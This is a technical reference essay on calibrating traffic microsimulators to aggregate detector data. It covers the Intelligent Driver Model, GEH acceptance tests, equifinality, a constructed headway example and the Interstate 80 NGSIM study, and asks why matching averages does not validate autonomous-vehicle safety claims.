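# Does matching aggregate traffic data validate a simulator for autonomous-vehicle safety claims?

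## How traffic simulators are fitted to road data and used for vehicle safety claims

Traffic microsimulation is computer simulation that moves each vehicle on a road separately, usually in steps of a second or less. Highway agencies use it to compare road layouts, signal timings and ways of handling congestion before they build anything. All 49 US state transportation departments that answered a survey for the National Academies' *Practices for Operational Traffic Simulation Models* (2025) use traffic simulation models, and their guidance is mostly about microsimulation. Researchers and developers of automated vehicles use similar programs to estimate whether these vehicles drive safely and whether roads become safer as more of them use the roads.

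Before relying on a simulator, engineers normally tune it until its flows, speeds and queues resemble those that detectors recorded on the real road. Detectors report averages over many vehicles, but a collision involves two or three vehicles over a few seconds, so a simulator with the right averages may not reproduce collisions accurately.

### Moving the vehicles

The core of such a program is a car-following model, a formula for how a driver accelerates given the driver's own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the vehicle ahead. One of the most common is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). In the version that Wang, de Souza and Karbowski (2024), in *Calibrating microscopic traffic models with macroscopic data*, use, the follower's acceleration is

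dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

where v is the follower's speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and s\* is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment:

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Δv is the closing speed, which is positive when the follower is faster. The exponent δ is usually 4, which leaves five parameters to set. The table lists their default values in SUMO, an open-source simulator, beside the values Wang and colleagues chose for an artificial test freeway.

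| Parameter | Meaning | SUMO default | Test freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | desired speed on an empty road | 32.0 m/s | 30.55 m/s |
| s₀ | smallest gap, kept even at a standstill | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| T | desired time headway to the vehicle ahead | 1.0 s | 1.4 s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 2.6 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking rate | 4.5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |

The first two terms in the bracket make the driver speed up on an open road and accelerate less near the desired speed. The last term makes the driver hold back when the gap is short. With the test-freeway values, when both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the follower's desired gap is 2.5 + 20 × 1.4 = 30.5 m. The follower settles a little further back, at about 34 m, where the terms in the bracket cancel out. If the leader suddenly drops to 15 m/s, the closing-speed term adds 29 m to the desired gap and the follower brakes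 at about 3.4 m/s². If T had been 1.0 s and everything else the same, the follower would have been only 25 m behind when the leader slowed.

Wang and colleagues describe the IDM as collision-free. Its simulated drivers know the gap exactly, react instantly and are never distracted. These assumptions matter little in a study of congestion, but they mean a safety researcher cannot estimate crash risk just by running the model and counting crashes.

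Car-following models cover driving within a single lane. A lane-changing model adds rules for when a driver decides to change lanes and which gaps the driver accepts. In SUMO, drivers change lanes for four reasons: to stay on their route (before an exit, for example), to let another vehicle in, to pass a slow vehicle, and to obey a keep-right rule. Each reason has a parameter for how eager the driver is to change lanes, and another parameter sets how small a gap the driver will accept. If there is no acceptable gap, the vehicle and its neighbours in the target lane act to create one.

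Neither set of rules determines how many vehicles arrive. Wunderlich, Vasudevan and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III*, the US Federal Highway Administration's guide to microsimulation, define demand as the number and mix of vehicles that wish to cross the study area during the simulated period. Traffic counts can understate demand, because a detector downstream of a jam misses the vehicles still waiting. The analyst therefore has to supply demand as a separate input, either as entry volumes with turning shares at each junction or as an origin-destination matrix, a table of trips between every pair of entry and exit zones. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's manual, *Microscopic Simulation Traffic Analysis* (2019), notes that 25 zones make 625 pairs and 50 zones make 2,500, usually far more unknowns than there are detectors.

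### What detectors record and what averaging removes

Three quantities describe traffic in the aggregate. Flow is the number of vehicles passing a point per hour, density is the number on a kilometre of road at one instant, and speed here means the average over the vehicles on that stretch. They obey

flow = density × speed.

Engineers cannot tell from a vehicle count alone whether a road is free-flowing or congested, so they also want speeds or travel times. For example, a lane with 20 vehicles per kilometre moving at 90 km/h carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, and so does a lane with 60 vehicles per kilometre moving at 30 km/h.

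The data mostly come from wire loops under the pavement or radar units at the roadside. For each lane, these sensors typically measure flow, average speed and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle covers the sensor). *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) describes such data as h(X), where X is the full set of vehicle trajectories and h groups the vehicles by time or place. Many different sets of trajectories give the same h(X), so an analyst who sees only h(X) cannot recover X.

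At 1,800 vehicles an hour in one lane, a 5-minute interval reduces 150 vehicles to two or three numbers, and a 15-minute interval does the same to 450. This discards the individual headways (the times between successive vehicles passing the same point) and the record of who followed whom and how closely. It also obscures short disturbances. If slow traffic takes two minutes to pass the sensor at 20 km/h and traffic moves at 90 km/h for the other thirteen, the 15-minute average is roughly 80 km/h, which looks like a slightly busy road. If a driver brakes hard halfway between two detectors and everyone behind recovers before the next one, the data contain no sign of it.

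### Calibration

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output is close to measured data. Wunderlich and colleagues want the analyst to hunt down coding errors first, since otherwise the tuning will bend driver behaviour to make up for a mistyped lane. After that the analyst goes round a loop:

1. Choose the parameters. Some are facts and stay fixed, such as how many lanes an incident closed. Others are open to adjustment, such as the mean headway in poor visibility. The fewer of these, the less work.
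2. Simulate the chosen period, with a warm-up beforehand, because the simulated road starts out empty.
3. Compare the simulated volumes, speeds or travel times with the measured ones.
4. Adjust and run again. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest starting with the parameters that govern how many vehicles get through each bottleneck and then turning to demand, with network-wide settings before local ones.

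They warn that the analyst can easily end up going in circles, where each repair causes a new problem somewhere else.

In the fourth step, Wunderlich and colleagues list the mean following headway, the driver's reaction time and the smallest gap a driver will accept for a lane change among the parameters that govern freeway bottlenecks. These parameters also determine how close simulated drivers come to hitting each other, but the analyst sets them by their effect on throughput. WisDOT gives the example of a headway of 0.85, which an analyst may need to reproduce today's congestion and should then keep in the model of a future year. The procedure doesn't require anyone to check whether local drivers actually follow at 0.85. According to the National Academies, Kentucky recommends values between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds for the corresponding parameter in Vissim, a commercial simulator. At 30 m/s,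 those values give following distances of 21 and 48 metres, before adding the standstill distance.

Software can run the loop. Wang and colleagues let a search algorithm propose parameter values, run SUMO with each proposal and keep those with a smaller root-mean-square error (RMSE),

RMSE = √[(1/n) · Σ(observed − simulated)²],

over all n combinations of detector and time interval. They chose an algorithm that searches widely because the problem can have several local minima, settings that no small change improves. Quite different settings may also fit about equally well, which modellers call equifinality.

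Hickert and colleagues doubt that "automatic" calibration is fully automatic. Someone still chooses the parameter ranges, leaves out parameters that seem unimportant and uses local knowledge to tune the starting conditions, and papers rarely document these choices. They also cite an estimate that collecting data for, building and calibrating a single freeway model takes 180 to 4,500 working hours. Because the work can take so long, an analyst has good reason to stop once the model passes the required tests, so it matters what those tests measure.

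### Acceptance tests

Most state departments, the National Academies found, still use variations on targets in the 2004 edition of the federal guide. A typical set looks at links, the stretches of road between two points in the model, and asks for modelled volumes within 15 per cent of the count on 85 per cent of the links that carry 700 to 2,700 vehicles an hour. Travel times should come within 15 per cent or one minute, whichever is greater, on 85 per cent of routes. And 85 per cent of links should score below 5 on the GEH statistic, which has its name from the initials of Geoffrey E. Havers:

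GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

M is the modelled hourly volume and C is the counted one. Suppose the model sends 1,600 vehicles an hour down a link where detectors counted 1,800. The difference is 200. Squaring it and doubling the result gives 80,000, dividing by the sum of the two volumes (3,400) gives 23.5, and the square root of that is 4.85. This is below the usual limit of 5, so the link passes even though the model is missing one in nine of the counted vehicles.

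The formula allows larger percentage errors on quiet roads, where a fixed percentage would be too strict. A model that puts 56 vehicles on a road where 100 passed also scores just under 5. Some agencies consider the usual limit lax. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Acceptability Criteria* set a limit of 3 for state roads under the older method. Wisconsin has replaced GEH with |M − C|/√C, also with a limit of 3, partly because GEH gives different scores to equal errors above and below the count. The earlier example, with 200 vehicles too few, scores 4.85 on GEH, but 200 too many would score 4.59. The earlier example scores 4.71 on Wisconsin's measure and fails.

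GEH compares only two traffic counts, so tightening the limit does not make it sensitive to speed. The lanes at 90 km/h and 30 km/h in the earlier example have equal counts, so the GEH between them would be zero.

The Federal Highway Administration's current guidance does not use the GEH statistic. Its page for the old guide, FHWA (2004), refers readers to the 2019 update by Wunderlich and colleagues, whose calibration chapter has no GEH test. A side-by-side comparison by TxDOT lists GEH under 2004 only. The old targets may never have been federal policy. FHWA attributed the calibration criteria to the Wisconsin DOT in the list of tables it published with the 2004 edition, and according to the foreword to the update, readers mistook illustrative examples for official guidance.

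The 2019 method starts by sorting days into groups with similar demand, weather and incidents, and picks one real day to represent each group. The analyst then compares the simulation with that day, interval by interval, on at least two measures: one of travel time or speed, and one of how a bottleneck behaves. With σ for the day-to-day standard deviation in an interval, the model must meet four criteria in a single run:

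1. 95 per cent of simulated values lie within 1.96σ of the representative day.
2. Two-thirds lie within 1σ, among them the values for two critical intervals, such as the two worst moments of the peak.
3. The average absolute error is no larger than the average difference between the representative day and the other days in its group.
4. The average signed error, which reveals a model that is consistently too slow or too fast, is no more than a third of that difference.

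Wunderlich and colleagues try this on an imaginary commuter route with 17 quarter-hour intervals. The other days differ from the representative day by 1.84 minutes on average. The simulated travel times are off by 1.1 minutes, which is acceptable, but nearly all of them are too long, by 1.0 minute on average. The fourth criterion allows only 0.61 minutes, so the model fails and the analyst has to tune it again.

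This is clearly a better test of congestion than GEH, because a model can no longer pass by getting the hourly totals right while its jam forms at the wrong time. Uptake has been modest because the method needs many days of data and more statistics than most offices are used to. Colorado lets smaller projects stay with the 2004 approach, and Kentucky considers the extra effort unnecessary for many of its projects. Agencies that apply the new criteria still usually measure travel times, speeds and throughput. Hale, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Investigation for Enhanced Calibration of Microsimulation Models*, report a long-standing worry among specialists that models that appear to fit such measures well get spacing and acceleration wrong.

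Validation means checking, on data not used in calibration, whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use, so passing an acceptance test is not quite the same thing. WisDOT also calls validation an independent process. But under its procedure, an analyst whose model misses the validation thresholds recalibrates it and checks it against the same targets again. After a few rounds, the benchmark data have influenced the calibration and are mostly no longer independent. The stated use matters just as much, because being accurate enough to choose between two ramp designs is not by itself a reason to trust a model on near-crashes.

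### Two kinds of safety claim

Crashes are too rare to count in most studies, so researchers use surrogate safety measures, which are based on more frequent events. The best known is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and path. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the IDM example, the follower who was 34 m back when the leader slowed by 5 m/s had a time to collision of just under 7 seconds, and the follower with the shorter headway had one of 5 seconds. An encounter counts as a conflict when the time to collision falls below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. Calculating time to collision requires the positions and speeds of two particular vehicles at the same instant, which a 5-minute average does not preserve.

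There is some direct evidence that a simulator can fit traffic data well and still predict safety inaccurately. Song and colleagues (2020), as summarised by the National Academies, examined two simulation packages calibrated on traffic indicators and found that their predictions of fuel use, emissions and safety were not accurate enough.

Different safety claims require a simulator to get different things right. One claim is that a particular automated vehicle drives safely. To test this, the vehicle's driving software, or a model of it, runs inside the simulation, with the other road users as background traffic. The outcome depends on how those road users behave around the vehicle, including how abruptly they cut in, how hard they brake, and how often they make foolish decisions. If the simulated drivers are too polite, the vehicle will pass easily even if the hourly traffic flows match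 the road data. A manufacturer might bring this kind of result to a regulator, and European and UN rules have their own tests of whether the simulator behind it is credible.

The other claim is that traffic as a whole becomes safer as automated vehicles spread. A researcher replaces a tenth or a half of the simulated human drivers with automated ones, for example, and counts the conflicts at each share. The automated vehicle is often an ordinary car-following model with different parameter values, not real driving software. Beza and colleagues (2022), also in the National Academies' review, concluded that automated vehicles in Vissim should have shorter standstill distances and headways than conventional ones. The forecast benefit then comes from the difference between two sets of parameters, and if the human set was fitted to throughput, any error in it carries over into the forecast.

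Forecasts of this second sort also need realistic congestion, because the number of close encounters depends on where queues form and how fast drivers reach the back of them. A model that fits individual drivers may still fail to reproduce congestion, which mainly damages forecasts for whole roads. A model may also reproduce congestion with unrealistic drivers, which damages both those forecasts and tests of single vehicles. Hickert and colleagues therefore suggest fitting the distribution of headways and the aggressiveness of lane changes, along with average flow, when the purpose is safety analysis or the testing of automated vehicles.

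## A constructed example of equal traffic counts and unequal collision risk

Two imaginary streams of traffic show how much the distribution of headways matters when the average stays the same. Each stream occupies one lane, and every vehicle is 5 m long and drives at a steady 20 m/s. In stream A, vehicles pass a detector exactly 2.0 seconds apart. In stream B, headways alternate between 0.8 and 3.2 seconds, so the average is also 2.0 seconds.

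A detector would count 1,800 vehicles an hour in either stream, or 150 in every five minutes. Both streams have 25 vehicles on each kilometre of road, and a vehicle covers the sensor for an eighth of the time in both. If the real road carried stream B and a simulator produced stream A, the simulator would have a GEH of zero and no error in speed or travel time.

Now suppose one driver brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². The driver behind reacts after one second and then brakes equally hard. Both cars need the same braking distance, about 33 m, so it cancels out. The follower needs room only for the distance covered before braking begins:

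required gap = speed × reaction time = 20 × 1 = 20 m.

The actual gap is the speed times the headway, minus the length of the car in front. In stream A that is 20 × 2.0 − 5 = 35 m, so every follower stops with 15 m to spare. In stream B, half the followers have 59 m and are safe, but the other half have only 11 m. Each of these closer followers loses 3 m of that gap before reacting. After that both cars slow at the same rate, so the follower closes the remaining 8 m at a constant 6 m/s and hits the leader 2.3 seconds after the leader starts braking.

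| | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 1,800 vehicles/h | 1,800 vehicles/h |
| Speed | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Density | 25 vehicles/km | 25 vehicles/km |
| Headways | all 2.0 s | half 0.8 s, half 3.2 s |
| Gaps | all 35 m | half 11 m, half 59 m |
| Followers who would hit a braking leader | none | half |

The share of followers that collide could be higher than half. If nine headways in ten were 0.8 seconds and the tenth were 12.8 seconds, the average would still be 2.0 seconds, and nine followers in ten would collide.

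While everyone drives at 20 m/s, the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite in both streams and does not reveal their difference in risk. One second after a leader brakes, the time to collision is 5.3 seconds in stream A and 1.3 seconds for the close followers in stream B, which is a conflict under a 1.5-second threshold. If nobody in the simulation brakes hard, an analyst will find no conflicts in either stream.

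Some other measures do distinguish the streams in advance. One is potential time to collision, which the online catalogue Criticality Metrics defines in *PTTC (Potential Time To Collision)*. It assumes that the leader brakes at a constant rate and the follower keeps a constant speed. With braking at 6 m/s², it is 3.4 seconds in stream A and 1.9 seconds for the short gaps in stream B. But calculating it too requires the individual gaps, which detector averages leave out.

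### How realistic the two streams are

Headways of 0.8 seconds are common on real roads. *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic*, by Neubert, Santen and colleagues, analyses twelve days of records from the German A1 near Cologne, with more than 500,000 vehicles at each measuring site. In free-flowing traffic the most common headway was 0.8 seconds, with a second peak at 1.8. Almost one driver in four followed at less than a second, so stream B exaggerates the number of close followers but not how close they are. Many of the shortest headways belonged to platoons of fast cars driving nearly bumper to bumper. *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic: microscopic description of traffic phases* reports such platoons of up to 14 vehicles, which pass a detector too quickly to show up in one-minute averages.

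The fixed reaction time is a bigger simplification. If distracted followers react after two seconds, they need a gap of 40 m to stop in time. Every follower in stream A then hits the car ahead, while the half of stream B with 59 m gaps still stop in time. Stream A now has more collisions than stream B, although the close followers in stream B hit harder, at 11.5 m/s compared with 7.7 m/s in stream A.

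Inattention of this kind may matter more than tailgating. *A Framework for Validating Traffic Simulation Models at the Vehicle Trajectory Level* (Xyntarakis, Alexiadis and colleagues, 2017), a report for the US Department of Transportation, cites a study of 100 cars fitted with sensors and cameras and driven in everyday use. In 86 per cent of the study's rear-end crashes, the follower had been more than two seconds behind when the event started. An analyst who has only the detector averages therefore can't tell which of the two streams is more dangerous. Even the full distribution of headways would not be enough without some knowledge of how attentive the drivers are.

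### Equifinality

The two streams are a simple case of equifinality, a term from geomorphology for similar landforms that result from quite different processes. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (2005), the hydrologist Keith Beven applies the term to whole models as well as parameter settings, because many of them can fit the available observations acceptably, which makes it hard to reject any. Here, one simulator might give all its drivers the same headway while another mixes tailgaters with cautious drivers. More hours of detector data would not help an analyst choose between them, because the two simulators' averages agree in every hour.

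Beven expects the problem wherever a model has many parameters relative to the information in the data. Modellers add parameters to represent more processes, often without collecting the data needed to determine them. Traffic simulators fit this description. Xyntarakis and colleagues point out that an analyst can correct a travel time on one stretch of road by changing the desired speed, the drivers' aggressiveness in overtaking or the number of trips. Hickert and colleagues note that unrealistically aggressive car-following can partly make up for a wrong table of trips. According to FHWA, a different search algorithm or starting point may also lead to different parameter values for the same calibration problem.

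Shanto, Gunter and colleagues tested to what extent this holds for the IDM in *Challenges of Microsimulation Calibration with Traffic Waves using Aggregate Measurements*. Two of the model's parameters, the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking rate b, do not affect the relation between density and flow in steady traffic, but they do affect whether a small speed change grows or dies out as it passes from car to car, and so whether stop-and-go waves form.

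The researchers simulated a congested single-lane road, treated one run as the real world and recorded average speeds at one sensor every 30 seconds. They then tried to recover a and b from those speeds by running 50 simulations for each of 54 combinations. This was an easy version of the task because they used the correct model and already knew every other parameter. Even so, in one case 42 of the 54 combinations had a lower average RMSE than the true one. When they treated each combination in turn as the true one, on average 43.5 per cent of the combinations fitted better than it did. The best of the seven other error measures they tried only reduced this to 31 per cent.

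Chance is part of the explanation. Waves reach the sensor at different times in every run, even with identical parameters, so a simulation that produces the right waves at slightly the wrong times scores poorly. This randomness makes calibration harder, but a safety analyst still ends up with the wrong values for how drivers accelerate and brake.

### From matching averages to a safety claim

The argument from a calibrated simulator to a claim about automated vehicles has four steps:

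1. The simulated averages match the road, so simulated drivers interact with each other as real drivers do.
2. Their interactions are right, so rare dangerous events are right too.
3. Dangerous events among human drivers are right, so reactions to an automated vehicle are also right.
4. Reactions to the automated vehicle are right, so the safety claim holds.

To infer interactions from averages, the analyst would have to show that only one pattern of driving could produce those averages, or measure individual vehicles. *Understanding widely scattered traffic flows, the capacity drop, platoons, and times-to-collision* takes the second approach. It compares the distribution of headways in simulated traffic with records of single vehicles, separately for free and congested traffic. A check like this would distinguish stream A from stream B.

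Realistic everyday driving in a simulator does not guarantee realistic emergencies, because most recordings contain hardly any emergencies to compare with the simulator's. The 100-car study found 214 near-crashes and 9 crashes per million vehicle-miles. At that rate, a camera that followed 5,000 vehicles for a mile each would capture about one near-crash. A simulator could match everything else in the recording and still be far off on emergencies. To infer realistic emergencies from realistic everyday driving, an analyst would need near-crash rates from much longer records and a model of the errors that cause near-crashes. Counting simulated crashes cannot replace this evidence, because the IDM produces none and, according to Xyntarakis and colleagues, those in some other simulators come from flaws in the program's logic and were never meant to represent real crashes.

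Even good data on near-crashes may come entirely from roads without automated vehicles. Suppose the leader in stream B is an automated vehicle that can handle the emergency by braking at 4 m/s² instead of 6. A follower who reacts after a second and brakes at 6 m/s² then gets only 6 m closer, so a gap of 11 m is enough. But if drivers learn that the automated vehicle brakes gently and start following it at 5 m, they will hit it. We would have to observe drivers to know whether they would do this. Xyntarakis and colleagues recommend validating the simulated driving both with and without the new technology, which requires data on how people drive near it.

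The safety claim also requires that the simulated automated vehicle behave like the real one, that the simulated situations resemble those the real vehicle will meet, and that any surrogate measure track actual crashes. The two streams show how much an error at the first step can matter. If drivers keep their usual gaps, a simulator that reproduces stream B will predict that gently braking automated vehicles prevent every collision in the example, while one that reproduces stream A will predict no benefit because it had no collisions to prevent.

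### The case for relying on a match

The best reason to compare averages is that a mismatch can refute a simulator. If a simulator sends the 1,800 vehicles an hour down the lane at 10 m/s instead of 20 m/s, its average gap is 15 m instead of 35 m. The averages alone, without trajectory data, show that its drivers face different conditions from those on the real road. *Transportation Planning and Traffic Flow Models* accordingly lists reproducing delays, queue lengths and road capacity as a first requirement of every traffic model, detailed or not.

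Beven (2018), in *On hypothesis testing in hydrology*, welcomes the rejection of models because it forces modellers to improve them, and suggests that the limits of acceptable error might depend on what a model is for. When a simulator is rejected, the analyst still has to find the cause, which may be an incorrect number of trips or a broken detector rather than the driver model.

A match with aggregate traffic data is some evidence that a simulator's drivers resemble real ones. Simulated drivers follow rules with plausible parameter ranges, and congestion emerges from those rules, so a simulator cannot produce arbitrary headways. If it gets the start, length and end of jams right on many different days, it has passed many tests it could have failed, and it would be odd if its drivers were nothing like real ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how many wrong simulators would also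 have passed. In the experiment by Shanto and colleagues, which used the right rules and plausible ranges, a large share of them often did.

Oikonomou and Yannis (2025), in *Validating traffic simulation for crash risk assessment using field crash data*, extracted conflicts from the simulator Aimsun Next, converted them into levels of crash risk and compared these directly with real crashes from 2017 to 2019. The simulation predicted a road's risk level with about 87.7 per cent accuracy, which suggests that simulated conflicts contain real information about where crashes happen. But the roads fell into only two groups, low risk and high risk, and sorting existing roads this way is much easier than predicting how often people will crash into a new kind of vehicle.

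### Two directions of failure

Critics of calibration make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a simulator fitted to individual drivers may not reproduce traffic as a whole. On Interstate 80, for example, models fitted driver by driver did not reproduce the upstream spread of congestion. The second is the converse, that a simulator fitted to overall traffic may not reproduce how individual drivers behave. This claim needs different evidence, such as the US test of near-crashes in a simulator fitted to average speeds and volumes, which Xyntarakis, Alexiadis and colleagues (2017) report in *Proof of Concept for the Trajectory-Level Validation Framework for Traffic Simulation Models*.

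The Interstate 80 result does not show that a simulator with unrealistic drivers can match aggregate traffic data. A model that misses the congestion has failed the aggregate comparison, so it is not evidence about the models that pass. Even if fitting a model driver by driver loses the congestion, every simulator that reproduces the congestion could still have realistic drivers.

The two failures also have different causes. Flow, speed and density are calculated from the paths of individual vehicles, so a simulator that got every path exactly right would also get these averages right. Models fitted to individual drivers can miss congestion only because the fit is approximate, and small errors can build up as each simulated driver responds to the one ahead. But a simulator can match the averages exactly and still get the individual paths wrong. Streams A and B have exactly the same flow,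 speed and density, so a stricter tolerance on those quantities could not distinguish them.

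## Interstate 80, where models fitted driver by driver lost the upstream spread of congestion

How much these small errors matter depends on how many drivers follow one another in the simulation. Researchers fitted a model separately to each of about 2,000 drivers on Interstate 80 in California, ran them all in one simulation, and compared the resulting congestion with that on the real road. The experiment appeared in a conference paper, *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns* (Punzo, Montanino and Ciuffo, 2014), and then in a journal version, *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns* (Montanino and Punzo, 2015).

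### The recording and its errors

The data come from the Federal Highway Administration's Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) programme. On 13 April 2005, cameras filmed northbound traffic in Emeryville, on San Francisco Bay. *Second-order models and traffic data from mobile sensors* (2012) describes the site as 1,650 feet (503 m) of road with six lanes, the leftmost a carpool lane, and an on-ramp at Powell Street. The experiment used the data from 4:00 to 4:15 pm. *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling* (2014) reports 2,052 vehicles in that period, with each vehicle's position recorded every tenth of a second.

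Researchers can use each path in a recording like this to fit a model of one driver, and all the paths together to calculate the speeds and densities that the fitted models should reproduce.

Errors in the recorded positions grow when an analyst converts the positions into speeds and accelerations. If the software misplaces a car by 10 cm in a single frame, the calculated speed is off by 1 m/s and the calculated acceleration by up to 20 m/s². *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) proposes smoothing the paths for this reason. Punzo and colleagues found more serious errors in the raw I-80 data, where 13 per cent of accelerations exceeded 3 m/s² and 7 per cent were braking harder than 5 m/s². About 4 per cent of vehicles appeared to exceed 110 km/h in congested traffic, and 7 per cent of the minimum spacings were below zero, which means that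 one car overlapped the next.

Since ordinary smoothing did not remove such errors, they cut out the impossible stretches and smoothed what was left. They then rebuilt the missing pieces from the distance the car had covered, the physical limits of cars and the need to stay behind the vehicle ahead, and smoothed the result again. The repaired paths also had to be consistent with each other. In one case, the repairs for 53 vehicles depended on one another in a circle, so they could not be done separately.

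When Punzo and colleagues averaged the speeds over cells of 10 m and 10 seconds, the raw and repaired data looked almost the same. An analyst with only those averages would not have noticed that some of the recorded cars overlapped. Few researchers seem to have worried about the errors at the time. Of 19 journal papers since 2012 that used NGSIM paths, only 5 had filtered them.

### Fitting the drivers one at a time

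They used the IDM for car-following. A search algorithm looked for the parameter values that minimized each driver's RMSE in the spacing to the car ahead. In these fits, the leader moved exactly as recorded and the model controlled only the follower, so an error in one driver's fit could not affect the next driver's.

For lane-changing they used MOBIL, a model in which a driver weighs the personal benefit of a lane change against its effect on others. It measures benefits as changes in acceleration. The driver changes lanes if

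own gain + p × (gain of new follower + gain of old follower) > threshold,

where the new follower is the driver who would end up behind in the target lane, and the old follower is the one left behind in the current lane. The politeness factor p sets how much the other two count. A further rule forbids any change that would force the new follower to brake harder than a set limit.

Suppose a lane change would increase a driver's acceleration by 0.6 m/s², reduce the new follower's by 0.8 m/s² and increase the old follower's by 0.2 m/s². With p = 0.3, the total is 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.8 + 0.2) = 0.42 m/s², which exceeds a threshold of 0.1 m/s², so the driver changes lanes. With p = 1, the total is zero and the driver stays in the lane.

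Lane changes are rare, and their exact timing is hard to predict. Punzo and colleagues therefore divided each driver's path into periods during which the neighbouring vehicles stayed the same, and checked only whether the model predicted a lane change in each period. They chose lane-changing parameters that kept both missed changes and false alarms low. All vehicles still moved as recorded. The IDM, using each driver's fitted car-following parameters, only supplied the accelerations that MOBIL compares, so errors in those parameters could distort the lane-changing parameters too.

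Up to this point no simulated driver had reacted to another simulated driver.

### The result

The final simulation combined the models. Vehicles entered the road as they had in the recording, and the researchers imposed the recorded downstream conditions on vehicles as they left. They treated merging from the on-ramp as a compulsory lane change under MOBIL. This set-up made the test easier, because the recording supplied both the demand and the traffic beyond the exit. The models only had to reproduce the upstream spread of congestion over half a kilometre.

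In simulations using the models fitted driver by driver, congestion was too light at the start of the stretch and too heavy at the end, and it did not spread as far upstream as on the real road. This happened whether the parameters came from the raw or the repaired data.

Punzo and colleagues also compared travel times, densities and the number of lane changes in each lane, but concluded that only the map of speeds over space and time showed how the models really behaved. For example, a simulated car that gains ten seconds at the start of the stretch and loses ten at the end has the right travel time and would pass the usual acceptance test for it. But a conflict forecast from the same simulation would put the back of the queue in the wrong place, and perhaps have drivers arrive there at the wrong speed.

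### Drawing drivers from distributions

In that simulation, each vehicle had the parameters of its own real driver. This is impossible in a forecast, because nobody has recorded the drivers yet. An analyst has to draw them from some distribution, and Punzo and colleagues tried four:

- **Empirical joint distribution:** the values of each fitted driver stay together, so any correlations between parameters survive.
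- **Empirical marginal distributions:** each parameter comes separately from its own fitted values, which removes the correlations.
- **Normal marginal distributions:** each parameter comes separately from a bell curve.
- **Uniform marginal distributions:** each parameter comes separately from a range in which every value is equally likely.

The choice of distribution had a large effect. With normal distributions, congestion did not propagate at all. The researchers attribute this to the drivers' behaviour averaging out. A normal distribution produces many drivers near the middle and few at the extremes, and perhaps it takes some unusual drivers to keep a disturbance going.

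Drawing each parameter separately from the real fitted values caused a different problem. Each value might be realistic, but the draws created unrealistic combinations that no real driver had, and false queues formed at the entrance. Suppose a simulated driver gets both a standstill gap of 3 m and a headway of 3 seconds. At 5 m/s this driver wants a gap of 18 m. Together with a 5 m car, that gap takes up 4.6 seconds of the lane's time. The recording has one vehicle per lane every 2.6 seconds on average, so the vehicles behind could not enter the road on time and would have to wait outside it.

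Punzo and colleagues recommend uniform distributions when the correlations between parameters are unknown, even though real drivers are surely not spread evenly over a range. Here, a more realistic-looking histogram for each parameter gave less realistic traffic, so an analyst cannot judge a simulated population by checking its parameters one at a time.

### How an error grows along a line of cars

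A line of vehicles is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from each vehicle to the one behind. If the disturbance grows, stop-and-go waves can form.

Khoudari, Ramadan and colleagues (2023), in *Macroscopic Manifestations of Traffic Waves in Microscopic Models*, describe this with a gain, the size of a driver's speed fluctuation divided by that of the driver ahead. The gain depends on the frequency at which the leader's speed goes up and down, and the line is string stable if the gain is at most 1 at every frequency. The table shows what happens to a 1 m/s dip in speed when the gain is the same for every driver.

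| Gain per vehicle | After 10 vehicles | After 30 vehicles | After 50 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| 1.00 | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.02 | 1.22 m/s | 1.81 m/s | 2.69 m/s |
| 1.05 | 1.63 m/s | 4.32 m/s | 11.5 m/s |

The calculation holds only for small disturbances. Traffic moving at 10 m/s, for example, cannot slow by 11.5 m/s, so the cars towards the back would stop.

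To find out whether a model is string stable, Khoudari and colleagues calculate how its acceleration responds to small changes in gap, speed and relative speed. For the IDM, at speeds well below the desired speed, their general criterion works out as

aT² + vT√(a/b) ≥ s₀ + vT.

The right-hand side is the gap that drivers keep in steady traffic. Khoudari and colleagues write that the stability of the IDM at a given density depends only on a and b, but the criterion also contains the headway T and the standstill gap s₀.

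With the test-freeway values from the first table in this reference (a = 1.5 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1.4 s, s₀ = 2.5 m) and traffic at 10 m/s, the left side is 15.1 m and the right side is 16.5 m, so the line is unstable. Raising a to 2 m/s² increases the left side to 17.9 m and makes the line stable. Lengthening the headway to 2 seconds instead also makes it stable, with 23.3 m on the left and 22.5 m on the right.

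A small change in how much a disturbance grows per vehicle has a large effect over many vehicles. With a = 1.5 m/s², the fastest-growing disturbances grow by about 0.2 per cent per vehicle, and a 1 m/s dip in speed is still only 1.1 m/s after 50 vehicles. With a = 1 m/s², they grow by 2.6 per cent per vehicle, and the dip reaches 3.6 m/s. After a single follower, the two dips differ by only a couple of centimetres per second, which would be hard to detect in a fit to one noisy path. An analyst could therefore fit every driver closely and still get the wrong amount of congestion.

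### What went wrong on Interstate 80

Wang and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated in the simulation, that the recording did not represent upstream demand, and that simulated drivers did not merge from the on-ramp as real drivers did.

Accumulated error is a plausible explanation. At 60 vehicles per kilometre, one lane of the I-80 stretch holds about 30 vehicles. If each simulated driver damped a slowdown by 5 per cent more than the real driver did, four-fifths of it would be gone by the time it reached the entrance. But errors can also make simulated drivers amplify a slowdown too much, so the errors of different drivers can partly cancel out. String stability explains how small errors could have a large effect, but it does not show that the errors on I-80 were all in the same direction.

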